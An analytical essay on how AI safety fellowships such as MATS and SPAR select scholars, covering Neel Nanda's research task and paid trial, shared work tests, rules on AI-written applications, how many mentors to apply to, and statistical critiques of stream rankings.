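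Neel Nanda gives every applicant the long task first and does not interview anyone. He leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, has worked with about 60 scholars. Applicants to his stream choose an interpretability problem, spend about 12 hours (20 at most) trying to make progress on it, and send him a write-up. They may spend up to two more hours on an executive summary. Time spent on general learning beforehand doesn't count. Applicants can also submit interpretability work they have already done, but Nanda holds it to a higher standard.

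Ideally, Nanda learns something new from an application. The applicant states a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the results clearly. He looks for clear writing, technical skill, truth-seeking, skepticism, pragmatism and good taste, by which he means choosing interesting problems and making good decisions. He advises applicants to try the obvious method before a complicated one. He will consider work on any problem if it shows strong research skill, but he is more excited by problems close to his current interests, and he publishes a long list of suggestions.

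About 32 applicants go on to a paid, five-week online trial, which Nanda calls the exploration phase. For the first three weeks they work part-time, reading papers, attending talks and working with other participants on projects that last a few days. They then work in pairs on a two-week, full-time research sprint. Nanda admits about eight people to the twelve-week program, based largely on the sprint, and they again work in pairs.

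These numbers stayed the same for the summer 2026 round. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gave a deadline of December 23, 2025, with decisions around January 12. The trial ran from February 2 to March 6, and Nanda was due to announce his final choices in mid-March for a program starting on June 1. By September 2026, MATS had not posted dates for a later round on his page.

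Nanda asks so much of applicants mainly because he wants the most promising people, including those who don't look good on paper. Five of his eight scholars in summer 2025 had little or no experience of mechanistic interpretability. The summer 2026 data also give his argument some support. MATS found 23 of his trainees among its general applicants, and central review had rejected 14 of them. His task clearly picks different people than central review does, though they may not be better.

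He also thinks the task simulates research realistically, and he designed it to be worth doing even for people he rejects. Someone who has never tried interpretability can find out in a weekend whether they like it.

Nanda admits that his assessment is still very noisy. Applicants choose different problems, and in 12 hours one hypothesis may produce a clean result while an equally sensible one produces nothing. The task is also too short to test some of the skills he cares about. In his advice to new researchers, he groups skills by how long feedback takes. Some get feedback in minutes or hours, such as debugging an experiment, some in weeks, such as knowing when to change direction, and some in months, such as coming up with good research ideas. A 12-hour task mainly tests the fastest skills. The sprint can show a little about changing direction, but no part of the process lasts long enough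 to show much about the slowest skills.

The sprint lets Nanda assess each person a second time, over a much longer period. Working in pairs makes the sprint more like the program itself, but it also makes it harder to tell who did what, and a good participant may be paired with a weak one.

This process takes applicants a lot of time. Nanda doesn't publish how many people apply, so the table is based on three assumed numbers of applicants. It also assumes that trial participants work 20 hours a week for three weeks and 40 hours a week for two.

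| Task | People | Hours each | Places | Applicant hours per place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastream take-home | 87 | 5 | 6 offers | 73 |
| Nanda's application task | 150 (assumed) | 12 | 8 | 225 |
| Nanda's application task | 300 (assumed) | 12 | 8 | 450 |
| Nanda's application task | 600 (assumed) | 12 | 8 | 900 |
| Nanda's paid trial | 32 | 140 (assumed) | 8 | 560 |

If 300 people applied, 268 of them would spend a total of 3,216 unpaid hours without reaching the trial. The trial takes more hours per place, but its participants receive a stipend, which was $4,800 in winter 2023–24.

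Participants in the trial get other benefits too. Nanda reports that the median participant considers it 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. In summer 2025, five people whom he didn't admit found other MATS mentors through the trial, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects. Conmy interviews sprint participants whom Nanda doesn't take. For the larger group rejected after the first task, before the trial, the only evidence of benefit is Nanda's reports that some enjoyed the task and a few decided to pursue research because of it.

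The trial has also become harder to pass. Nine of the 19 people who completed it in summer 2023 continued, then 10 of 30 in winter 2023–24, and about 8 of 32 in the recent rounds. Nanda warns that the competition is very stressful for some participants and that the trial is hard to combine with a full-time job. In an earlier round, someone complained that people who had kept their summer free could learn near the end of the training phase that they had no place. The summer 2026 schedule gave more notice, with about eleven weeks between the final decisions and the start of the program.

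Few other mentors could justify copying the whole process. A mentor with one place and 200 applicants (also assumed) would use 2,400 hours of applicants' time to choose one scholar, and would have no trial places to offer the others. Such a mentor could give the research task only to shortlisted applicants and pay them for it. MATS does something similar in its separate Residency program, inviting shortlisted applicants to either an interview or a paid work test.

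### Tests that several streams share

When several streams need the same skill, applicants can take one test for all of them. In summer 2026, streams in MATS's Empirical track could opt into a research-taste test based on a fictional scenario about nanobots, in which applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction. The autumn 2026 version also used a fictional scenario, and applicants had to come up with hypotheses and decide which follow-ups to prioritize. One applicant to OpenAI's stream spent about an hour and a half on it. Mentors can use a test like this to see how someone reasons about evidence that is new to everyone, but not whether they know a particular agenda or can carry out the experiments they recommend.

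About 394 people took the summer 2026 test. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives an AUC of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.69) for predicting whom streams ranked. MATS also sorted the results into grades:

| Grade | Takers | Average score | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 26 (47%) |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 49 (28%) |
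| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 19 (21%) |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 6 (12%) |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.2 | 3 (12%) |

The test works better as one piece of evidence than as a cutoff. A mentor who refused to read anyone in the "near" or "below" groups would have skipped 141 people, including 25 whom at least one stream ranked. Even the AUC of 0.63 may overstate the test's value, because mentors presumably saw the scores. If they took them into account, some of the agreement between scores and rankings would exist even if the test measured nothing useful.

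Its main advantage is measuring something MATS's composite score misses. Among the people who took the test, the composite had an AUC of 0.62, and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.03. Two unrelated scores of that quality should together reach an AUC of about 0.68 if both are roughly bell-shaped. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, the combination reached 0.67. The confidence interval for the 0.045 improvement just includes zero, so the improvement is promising but not established.

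The test could probably be shorter. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* recommends cutting it to one part. Scores on the two parts had a correlation of 0.64, and the first part alone matched mentors' choices as well as the whole test did.

A shared writing test for policy and governance applicants did worse. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* reports an AUC of 0.53 among 82 takers (confidence interval 0.38 to 0.69). Its commentary describes ranked applicants' scores as visibly higher, but its table gives both groups an average of 3.2 and a median of 3.5. Only 16 of the takers were ranked, so the test may have some value that these data can't detect, but there is no good evidence for it yet.

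### Conflicting rules on language models

By default, MATS forbids text written by language models in applications, monitors for it, and may disqualify people who break the rule. But Nanda strongly recommends using language models in his task, for writing as well as for code, because he wants to know how good a researcher someone will be with the tools they would really use. In the August 2025 round, he suggested particular tools and offered applicants a 600,000-token file of interpretability material to give to a model. He holds applicants responsible for the result and rejects write-ups that read like careless machine output.

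These rules don't formally contradict each other, because the default allows exceptions, but they are easy to mix up. Someone who applies to Nanda and to three other streams may use a model to polish a project description for one form, then break the rules by pasting it into another. The autumn 2026 coding test came with its own AI assistant, while MATS had flagged people for misusing AI in the previous cohort's research-taste test. MATS also advises prospective applicants to use language models to understand papers and brainstorm.

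Many applicants also seem to use AI to write their answers. For summer 2026, MATS ran applicants' text through Pangram, which estimates whether AI wrote a passage. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants, or 37%. On the question that most people answered, streams ranked 5.1% of those with flagged text and 9.7% of those whose text looked human. Reviewers may have penalized the flagged writing, or weaker applicants may have relied more on AI. Pangram also makes mistakes, particularly with people who write in a second language and use AI to edit their English. It can't detect an idea that came from a model if the applicant rewrote it in their own words.

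The right rule on AI use depends on what the task is for. In a 12-hour project, an applicant still has to choose a problem, run experiments and decide whether to believe the results, so Nanda can learn something about them even if a model wrote much of the code. A mentor may learn nothing about an applicant from a 300-word answer to a conceptual question if a model wrote it. Nanda's approach will need regular checking, since better models can do more of a 12-hour project with little help from the applicant.

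### A procedure for mentors

There is little direct evidence on how to write a good task, so much of this procedure is judgment.

1. Name the skill. Before writing anything, the mentor should finish the sentence "I need someone who can ...", and then choose the cheapest task that would show it. This is judgment, because nobody has compared streams that do this with streams that don't. A mentor has probably tested the wrong skill if they keep wanting to interview people who did badly on the task, or if they later wish their scholars had an ability that no question covered.

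2. Cap the time, and keep long tasks for a shortlist. There is evidence that this saves work, both from the megastream's numbers and from the second half of the research-taste test, which added almost nothing. The exact limits are judgment, but an hour or two for everyone and up to five for a shortlist seems reasonable. The cap isn't working if many people on the shortlist never submit anything, or if some submissions plainly took 30 hours. At the megastream, up to 22% of those invited didn't complete the take-home.

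3. Fix the scoring before reading. Three or four criteria are enough, each with a description of a weak and a strong answer. More detail than that is probably not worth the time, as the mentor with the scoring spreadsheet found. Nanda publishes his criteria along with successful past applications, which also helps applicants. This step is judgment too, as MATS's data don't compare mentors who fixed their scoring with those who didn't. To notice drifting standards, a mentor can score the first ten submissions again after reading the last one. If the marks have moved, the early applicants faced a different test.

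4. Try the task on current scholars, and on a language model. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. In 2022, a formatting error left the instructions for Soares and Hebbar's questions with different numbers from the problems themselves, and someone had to ask in public which ones were mandatory. A single trial run would probably have caught this. The task is unclear if current scholars ask what it means, and it measures the wrong thing if scholars whom the mentor considers excellent do no better than the average applicant. It is too easy for a model if the model's unedited answer would make the shortlist. The people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI in the research-taste test scored as highly, on average, as the top group.

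5. Put the rule on language models at the top of the task. The 37% figure is evidence that a general rule elsewhere on the website isn't enough, even allowing for Pangram's errors. What the rule should be is judgment. A mentor should suspect that models are doing the thinking if many answers propose the same idea in similar words, or if applicants can't explain their own proposals in an interview.

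6. Tell applicants how much the task counts. This is judgment, supported by a few applicants' experiences. One applicant for summer 2024 wrote answers for 13 mentors, got interviews with three of them, and received an offer from another mentor whose questions they had skipped. If the mentor only skims an answer for obvious problems, applicants should know that before they spend two hours on it. The sign of trouble is a pile of long, careful answers to a question that hardly affects the decision, or a promising applicant who left the decisive question blank.

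## Choosing which mentors to apply to

MATS doesn't limit how many mentors applicants can apply to, but each extra set of questions takes hours that they could spend improving their answers for another mentor. Whether an extra application is worth those hours depends mainly on how much mentors agree about whom they want.

### What one more application adds

Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of being accepted by each of eight mentors. If the mentors' decisions are independent, so that one rejection doesn't change the chance of another, the chance that all eight reject the applicant is 0.9 to the power of eight, or 43%. The chance of at least one acceptance is then 57%. If all the mentors make the same decision, the chance of at least one acceptance is 10%, because an applicant rejected by one mentor is rejected by all of them.

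Mentors partly agree about which applicants to accept, so extra applications help less than they would if mentors' decisions were independent. For example, suppose a fifth of applicants have a 50% chance with every mentor, the rest have no chance with any, and nobody knows who is in which group. An applicant then has a 10% chance with one mentor, but applying to eight raises the chance of at least one acceptance to only about 20%.

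| Applications | Independent decisions | Partly shared | Identical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 19% | 10% |
| 8 | 57% | 20% | 10% |

In the middle case, one rejection is evidence that the remaining applications are less likely to succeed, and the chance of acceptance by the next mentor falls from 10% to 5.6%.

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) proves a similar result for a whole market. The employers in its model all want the same people but can only estimate how good each applicant is. Sending more applications doesn't improve an applicant's chances if the employers share one estimate, but it does if each employer makes its own, because the applicant then needs only one of the estimates to be high enough. The number of places is fixed, however, so people who apply more take places from people who apply less.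 If everyone in a fellowship doubled their applications, the average chance of a place would not change, and mentors would have twice as many applications to read.

Fellowship mentors also want different things, which the model leaves out. In MATS's summer 2026 data, for instance, interpretability streams put more weight on mathematics, while streams on the control and oversight of AI systems put more on software engineering. For an applicant with both skills, a second application is therefore less likely to fail for the same reason as the first if it goes to a different kind of stream. But all MATS streams use the same central review result, so applying to more of them doesn't help someone who fails that review.

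### SPAR's acceptance figures

SPAR publishes the share of fall 2025 applicants who got into at least one project, grouped by how many projects they applied to. If decisions were independent and everyone in a group sent the number of applications at the midpoint of the group's range, the chance of acceptance per application would be 1 − (1 − A)^(1/n), where A is the share accepted and n is the number of applications.

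| Applications | Accepted somewhere | Midpoint | Implied chance per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% | 1.5 | 9% |
| 3–5 | 20% | 4 | 5% |
| 6–10 | 33% | 8 | 5% |

If the 9% had held for everyone, eight applications would have given a 52% chance of a place, well above the actual 33%. One possible reason for the gap is that mentors partly agree on whom to accept. Another is that people apply to their best matches first and probably spend less time on each application when they write eight.

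These figures don't show the effect of an extra application, because the groups contain different people. Those who sent six to ten applications may have had more free time, or skills that suited more projects, and more than 13% of them might have been accepted with only two applications. There could also be a bias in the other direction, because most SPAR mentors review applications as they arrive, so someone accepted early may stop applying and count as a success in the smallest group. If SPAR records first choices, it could compare how often applicants in each group got into their first-choice project. A higher rate for the 6–10 group would suggest that they were stronger applicants.

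The 33% figure probably applies to a minority of applicants. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an account by someone who applied to seven programs, puts SPAR's overall acceptance rate that season at about 18%. If that is right and nobody sent more than ten applications, at most a quarter of applicants sent six or more.

SPAR recommends applying widely because mentors evaluate every application independently. But even mentors who don't consult each other can make correlated decisions, because they may reject the same person for the same weakness.

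An applicant's choice of projects may matter more than the number they apply to. SPAR expected to take about 2.5 people per project in fall 2025. If the project with 249 applications and the one with five each took that many, the average applicant's chance would be 1% at the first and 50% at the second. The real difference was probably smaller, because a project with five applicants may need a rare skill, and its mentor can turn all of them down. SPAR puts a "Fewer applications" badge on less competitive projects, but warns that those places can fill quickly once the badge attracts attention.

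### More streams at MATS

MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* covers the 1,059 people who applied to streams for summer 2026. The last column applies the formula used for SPAR to each group's average number of streams.

| Streams applied to | Applicants | Average composite score | Ranked by a stream | Implied chance per stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 219 | 1.29 | 5.5% | 4% |
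| 3–5 | 246 | 1.37 | 18.7% | 5% |
| 6–10 | 292 | 2.07 | 17.5% | 2% |
| 11–15 | 142 | 2.32 | 26.8% | 3% |
| 16–20 | 78 | 2.67 | 29.5% | 2% |
| More than 20 | 82 | 2.51 | 23.2% | 1% |

People with higher composite scores applied to more streams (the correlation was 0.43). MATS tries to separate the effects of the two with a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of being ranked change with each factor while the other stays the same. A typical difference between applicants (one standard deviation) in the number of streams went with 32% higher odds, compared with 21% for the composite (the coefficients were 0.28 and 0.19). MATS nevertheless concludes in its commentary that the composite accounts for most of the effect and that the effect of extra streams is small.

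Even so, the benefit is modest for the work involved. Judging by the table, one standard deviation is about seven streams. For an average applicant, applying to seven more streams is associated with a rise from about 18% to 22% in the chance that at least one stream ranks them. At two hours each, those applications would take 14 hours to write. MATS gives no confidence intervals for the coefficients, so the true increase could be much larger or smaller.

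The adjustment is also incomplete. MATS designed the composite for the Empirical track, so it measures other applicants' strength poorly, and it doesn't capture how much effort people put into their answers. Success rates also differed by track. By MATS's count, streams ranked 33% of the Theory applicants who reached them, 23% of Empirical applicants and 15% of Policy & Strategy applicants. If Theory applicants had fewer suitable streams, their higher success rate may partly explain why people with three to five streams did so well despite a low average composite.

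The best evidence for applying to a few more streams is that streams ranked the second group more than three times as often as the first, though the two groups' average composites were almost the same. The third group applied to about twice as many streams as the second and had higher composites, but did no better. A reasonable guess is that applying to three to five streams is much better than applying to one, and that the benefit of each further stream falls quickly.

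### Twelve interviews and five acceptances

The summer 2024 applicant whom five MATS mentors accepted had applied to many mentors. They wrote answers for 13 of them, but only three of their twelve interview invitations came from that group, not counting two mentors who sent follow-up questions. They first accepted the offer from the mentor whose questions they had skipped for lack of time, but eventually chose another opportunity over MATS.

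All this took 31 hours. The first written answers took only six or seven of those hours, or about half an hour per mentor. Most of the rest came after mentors had shown interest and went into follow-up questions, interviews and preparation, including nine interviews in a single week.

Most interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and one took 75. Mentors most often asked for research ideas on a question they were planning to study, then pressed the applicant to make them more concrete. They also asked about career plans and practical matters, such as whether the applicant wanted to stay for the extension. Technical questions about machine learning were less common, and nobody asked for formulas or stories about overcoming a challenge. Some mentors left most of the time for the applicant's questions. The applicant regretted spending so long on the details of mentors' old papers, because some mentors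 had moved on to other subjects. Two years later, the applicant to OpenAI's stream also made the mistake of spending too long on old papers.

This case is weak evidence on whether applying widely works. The applicant had helped build a well-known test of hazardous knowledge in language models and had worked on evaluations at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Mentors were most interested in these two projects. MATS had rejected the applicant in earlier rounds. The applicant had wondered whether they should have tried more mentors, but later concluded that they had lacked relevant research.

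They also got far more acceptances than they needed. Five of the twelve mentors accepted them, so if they had interviewed with only four, picked at random, they would still have had a 93% chance of at least one acceptance. Their extra applications mostly gave them a choice of mentors, which is worth less now that MATS makes each successful applicant a single offer. People with five acceptances are probably also more likely to write about their experience than people with none.

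Written answers still matter, despite this case. The applicant to OpenAI's stream had no machine-learning experience on their résumé and credited their interview to their answer. Applicants need a good answer to make up for their résumé unless they have directly relevant research, which may be enough to get them an interview.

### Applying widely or applying well

SPAR encourages people to apply to as many projects as they have time and energy for. MATS suggested in 2023 that one strong application might be worth more than moderate applications to several mentors. It gave similar advice in autumn 2026, according to *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, telling applicants that applying to more streams doesn't lead to much better results. The applicant who wrote that account thought this was silly at first, but now recommends applying to three to five streams.

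Much of the disagreement comes from how long it takes to apply. The applicant in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* applied to five SPAR projects in eight hours, partly because two of them had no questions, and got in after another hour of interviews. SPAR first rejected them by mistake, and they got their place only after both mentors who had interviewed them asked what had happened. They also spent 13 hours on MATS stream applications and got no offer. The only work test they received there was from a mentor they hadn't applied to.

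Suppose an applicant has time for either six moderate applications with a 5% chance each or three strong ones. If mentors decide independently, the six give a 26% chance of at least one acceptance, so each strong application needs a chance of almost 10% to do as well. If mentors all make the same decision, the three strong applications are better as long as each has a chance above 5%. MATS's advice therefore makes more sense the more mentors agree and the more a good answer can change their minds, while SPAR's makes more sense when applications are short and the projects need different skills.

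### A way to choose

Applicants should first check whether they can point to finished work that demonstrates the required skills. SPAR warns that mentors often want very specific expertise and may turn down brilliant people who lack it, and it suggests searching the project list for terms such as "PyTorch" or "law". Someone who has never written a proof has a small chance of getting into a stream that needs them, even if they apply to many such streams. But applicants shouldn't treat a typical background as a requirement. The applicant to OpenAI's stream would have ruled themselves out by doing so.

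The next filter is interest in the mentor's work. The same applicant wrote about 1,000 words for a Meta stream whose work didn't particularly excite them, and later regretted spending the time. Someone who can't think of a project they would like to do with a mentor will probably write a weak answer, and may not want the offer anyway.

The applicant can then compare how competitive the remaining streams are. This depends on the number of places as much as the number of applicants, although programs rarely publish both. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* recommends streams with several mentors, because one set of answers reaches all of them. If those mentors decide together, the applicant doesn't get several independent chances, but the stream may have more places. At SPAR, applying early also helps, since a mentor who reviews applications as they arrive may fill a place before the deadline.

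Spreading applications across more and less competitive mentors is also better than sending them all to famous ones. If admissions decisions were independent, economic theory would favor several ambitious applications and no safe ones. *Hedging When Applying* (Ali and Shorrer, 2025) shows that a mix of ambitious and safe choices is better when rejection by one school makes rejection by more selective schools more likely. Shorrer explains in the American Economic Association's *Diversifying college applications* (2026) that applicants should choose their second school as if the first had already rejected them, because they will need it only if that happens. Having a backup also lets them aim higher with their first choice.

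Few MATS mentors, if any, are safe choices, so an applicant who wants a safer option may have to apply to another program. That takes less work than starting from scratch. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* describes an applicant who reused polished general answers from their MATS application elsewhere, and could use the same references and coding score for Astra. They spent about 60 hours applying to seven programs and received offers from SPAR, Astra and ERA, another AI safety fellowship.

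Finally, the applicant has to fit the list into the time available. Autumn 2026 applicants had about a week for MATS's tests and stream questions together. With 12 hours for writing and two hours per question, a person can answer six questions well, which might cover four streams. A stream with worse odds can be a better use of time if it has fewer questions. A 3% chance at a stream with one question gives 1.5 percentage points per hour, while an 8% chance at a stream with four questions gives one. The applicant should write the answers in order of preference, so that if time runs out, the weakest answer goes to the stream they want least.

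## How mentors judge applicants and how far they differ

Mentors often disagree about the same applicant. MATS allows for cases in which one mentor would barely accept someone whom another strongly prefers. Whether a program should worry depends on why they disagree. Mentors with different projects ought to want different people, but if two mentors with nearly the same project disagree, one of them may be turning away the better applicant.

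### What streams say they want

According to MATS, all mentors look for evidence that an applicant can learn quickly, do strong research and produce meaningful results. Beyond that, the descriptions of individual streams have little in common.

ARC lists three essential requirements in MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*. Applicants need mathematics at the level of a strong undergraduate mathematics major at a top-20 university. They must be able to do productive research without a formal problem statement, because ARC's researchers spend much of their time working out how to state the problem. ARC also wants people who might join it full-time by September 2027, which has more to do with hiring than with skill. ARC prefers applicants with machine-learning engineering experience but doesn't require it, and having run experiments on small neural networks is enough to meet this preference.

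Mentors in the biosecurity stream on physical defenses ask for almost no credentials. A background in engineering or the physical sciences may help, but MATS tells applicants it is definitely not required. The mentors mainly want someone who will try many angles on a problem and keep a "dogged attitude", looking for chances to turn the findings into later projects or even a new organization. They also expect scholars to be familiar with rough quantitative estimates and happy to change direction.

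According to MATS's page *David Lindner*, scholars in his stream need strong machine-learning engineering skills and a background in technical research. Lindner proposes the projects and warns applicants not to expect to work on their own ideas. His scholars work in teams of two or three, so he also asks for good communication and teamwork. Someone with original ideas who prefers to work alone might do well at ARC but badly in Lindner's stream.

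Other mentors describe personal qualities more than skills. One mentor in MATS's *Founding & Field-Building* is open to many backgrounds but writes, "I work best with people who are intense". Another cares most that the scholar is excited about the project and that the mentor is the right person to support them.

Some of these differences come from the track. MATS gives little weight to education and seniority in the Empirical track but wants "deep mathematical maturity" in the Theory track. Streams within a track also differ. For example, one Empirical stream asks for a background in statistical physics or nonlinear dynamical systems.

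Published criteria help applicants rule streams out, but they don't explain many of the final decisions. They rarely cover how far strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. SPAR also warns that the difference between accepted and rejected applicants can be small because more people meet the criteria than mentors can take.

### Fit, taste and noise

Two mentors may rank the same applicants differently because their projects need different skills (fit), because they consistently prefer different kinds of people (taste), or because their judgments vary from day to day (noise). These causes are hard to tell apart, even with detailed descriptions of what the mentors want.

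One London stream at MATS covers some of the same research as ARC and sets almost the same standard in mathematics. However, its mentor considers good technical communication essential, while ARC doesn't list it. ARC considers the ability to work without a formal problem statement essential, but the London mentor only prefers it.

This could reflect the London mentor's taste, if they enjoy working with people who explain things well, or it could reflect fit with how the projects are run. The London mentor plans to discuss a few projects with each scholar and expects the scholar to settle on one problem by the third week, while most ARC scholars work on several projects. A scholar who starts from a mentor's problem may have less need to formulate one.

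Applicants' scores don't settle the question either. In this invented example, two mentors score four applicants out of 10:

| Applicant | Mentor X | Mentor Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

X would take A first and Y would take C first. Perhaps A is a mathematician, C is a programmer, and each mentor chose the person their project needs. Perhaps the projects are identical, but X likes bold proposals and Y likes careful ones. Or X read A's application in a good mood and C's at the end of a long evening, and would reverse the order next month. All three stories produce exactly the same table, because each score is a sum of parts that the mentors never see separately:

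score = general strength + fit + taste + noise

More scores would help separate noise, fit and taste. If a mentor scores the same applications again after forgetting the first marks, any change is noise. If two mentors score applicants for one project that they have agreed on, differences in fit should disappear, and any disagreement that persists through repeated scoring is taste. The summer 2026 data have only one ordering from each stream, so MATS can't use them to distinguish taste from noise. It can get some idea of fit by comparing groups of streams that do different kinds of research.

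### What three families of streams favored

MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* sorts the summer 2026 streams open to Empirical applicants into subject groups. Three groups were large enough to compare: interpretability, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and the control and oversight of AI systems.

For each family of streams, MATS used a logistic regression to relate the five grades in an applicant's composite score to the odds that at least one stream in the family would rank them. Each regression covered the people who had applied to at least one stream in that family.

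| | Interpretability | Capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Applicants | 604 | 699 | 627 |
| Ranked by a stream in the family | 41 (6.8%) | 60 (8.6%) | 59 (9.4%) |
| Applicants in the regression | 325 | 335 | 325 |
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Machine-learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
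| Mathematics | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |

The last five rows are standardized coefficients. Each gives the change in the log odds of being ranked when one grade rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The mathematics coefficient of +1.16 for interpretability streams multiplies the odds by e^1.16, or about 3.2, so an applicant with a 7% chance of being ranked would have about a 19% chance if their mathematics grade were one standard deviation higher. At a capability evaluations stream, where the soft skills coefficient is −0.43, the same rise in the soft skills grade would lower a 9% chance to about 6%.

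MATS gives no margins of error for these numbers, but it is possible to estimate them. If the five grades were unrelated to each other, the standard error of each coefficient would be roughly

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of people in the regression and p is the share whom streams ranked. With the published shares, this comes to 0.22 for interpretability, 0.20 for capability evaluations and 0.19 for control and oversight.

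The true errors are larger, because the grades probably overlap. Good machine-learning engineers tend to be good software engineers too, and the regression then has trouble working out which skill mattered. If the overlap widens the errors by 30% (an assumption), a single coefficient has a standard error of about 0.26, and a difference between two families has one of about 0.37. These are the six contrasts that matter most:

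| Contrast | Difference | Divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: interpretability over capability evaluations | 1.27 | 3.4 |
| Mathematics: interpretability over control | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| Soft skills: control over capability evaluations | 0.89 | 2.4 |
| Research skills: interpretability over capability evaluations | 0.71 | 1.9 |
| Soft skills: interpretability over capability evaluations | 0.64 | 1.7 |
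| Software engineering: control over interpretability | 0.40 | 1.1 |

Five grades and three pairs of families allow 15 comparisons, so one ratio could easily exceed 2, a common threshold for a real difference, by chance. The interpretability streams' preference for mathematics looks real. The difference in soft skills is plausible but less certain, and the one in software engineering could easily be chance. MATS lists all of these differences among its most robust findings. That seems too generous for all of them except mathematics, especially since they come from a single cohort.

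The regressions may also include very few successful applicants. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* found complete grades for only 65 of the 147 Empirical applicants whom streams had ranked (44%), compared with 415 of the 644 whom no stream had ranked (64%). If the share was also about 44% within each family, each regression included between 18 and 27 ranked people. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten per coefficient, which would be 50 here. With as few as these regressions may have had, coefficients tend to come out too large. The ranked people with missing grades may also have differed from those with complete grades.

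MATS's commentary describes the control family's weight on mathematics as strongly negative, but its table gives +0.15, which is slightly positive and well within the margin of error. MATS's overview of these results doesn't repeat the claim. An applicant to a control stream therefore has no reason to hide a mathematics degree.

The negative coefficient for soft skills needs similar caution. It is only 1.7 standard errors below zero, and people who evaluate dangerous capabilities are unlikely to dislike good communicators. Applicants with high soft-skills grades may have lacked something the grades don't measure.

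Machine-learning engineering has a small positive coefficient in all three families, but it had a negative one when MATS pooled all the streams. The sign may differ because pooling mixes streams with different success rates. For example, if mathematicians with little engineering experience applied to streams that ranked a larger share of their applicants, engineering experience would appear to hurt applicants in the pooled data even if no mentor counted it against them. None of these coefficients is far enough from zero to support a firm conclusion.

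Interpretability mentors probably prefer mathematics because a lot of interpretability research uses it. But MATS averaged over eight streams, and two or three very mathematical ones could account for most of the effect. Applicants are therefore better off checking what a particular stream asks for than assuming it follows its family. MATS also had to make some arbitrary decisions when grouping streams into families. For example, it counted one stream in both interpretability and control, which makes those two families look more alike than they are.

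Policy streams are harder to compare with these families because MATS used a different rubric for their applicants. MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?* explains that this rubric replaced technical execution with analytical communication. Research skills still predicted mentors' choices best, with an AUC of 0.79, versus 0.66 for analytical communication. Both figures are probably too high, because the sample appears to include people whom central review had screened out before any mentor could rank them.

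MATS suggests showing each stream an advisory score for its family next to the composite score. This makes sense for the mathematics grade in interpretability, but it would be premature for the other grades, because mentors might treat a weight based on about 20 people as their colleagues' considered preference.

### Individual streams and the composite score

MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* reports the correlation between each stream's ranking and the ranking by composite score, for the 25 streams that ranked at least five people. A correlation of +1 means that the two rankings are identical, −1 that they are opposite, and 0 that they are unrelated. MATS concludes that streams differ substantially in how closely they follow the composite.

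However, the size of the correlations depends heavily on how many people a stream ranked:

| People ranked | Streams | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Typical size from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | −0.60 | +0.70 | 0.50 |
| 6–8 | 9 | −0.60 | +0.88 | 0.38–0.45 |
| 9–10 | 5 | −0.37 | +0.24 | 0.33–0.35 |
| 12–24 | 4 | −0.03 | +0.25 | 0.21–0.30 |

Every correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 comes from a stream that ranked eight people or fewer. The four streams that ranked the most people have similar correlations.

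Chance would produce this pattern. Of the 120 ways to order five people, 21 have a correlation of −0.60 or lower with any given order. A mentor who ranked five applicants at random would therefore seem to disagree strongly with the composite 17.5% of the time. For n people in random order, the variance of the correlation is 1/(n − 1), and its square root is the typical size in the table.

The same formula gives a test for all 25 streams together. Their correlations have a mean of about 0.15 and a variance of about 0.18. If all the streams followed the composite equally closely, the expected variance would be about 0.17, which is the average of 1/(n − 1) over the streams. The two variances are so close that the comparison doesn't show that the streams differ in how closely they followed the composite. Giving more weight to the streams that ranked more people leads to the same conclusion.

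Even the +0.88 is not very surprising. A random order of eight people reaches it about once in 276 tries, but a random order of five reaches it once in 24. Many of the lists are short, so if the orders were random, there would be about a 33% chance of at least one of the 25 streams reaching it.

The data also don't show that the streams are all alike, because there are too few people per stream to distinguish large differences from none. If the streams' true correlations varied with a standard deviation of 0.3, a large difference in practice, the expected variance would be about 0.26. Even then, 25 streams could come out at 0.18 by luck, perhaps one time in seven.

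MATS then looks for the single grade that each stream seems to follow most closely, which makes the problem worse. When five people are ranked at random, the ranking's correlation with any one grade is 0.7 or more in either direction 23% of the time. With five unrelated grades, at least one will show a correlation that strong 73% of the time. One stream's ranking of five people has a correlation of −0.97 with their software engineering grades, but its mentors are very unlikely to have been looking for weak programmers.

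MATS recommends talking to the mentors whose streams have negative correlations. A conversation takes little time, and the mentors may explain something that the composite misses. But MATS shouldn't begin by assuming that these mentors have unusual standards, because different streams would probably have negative correlations next time.

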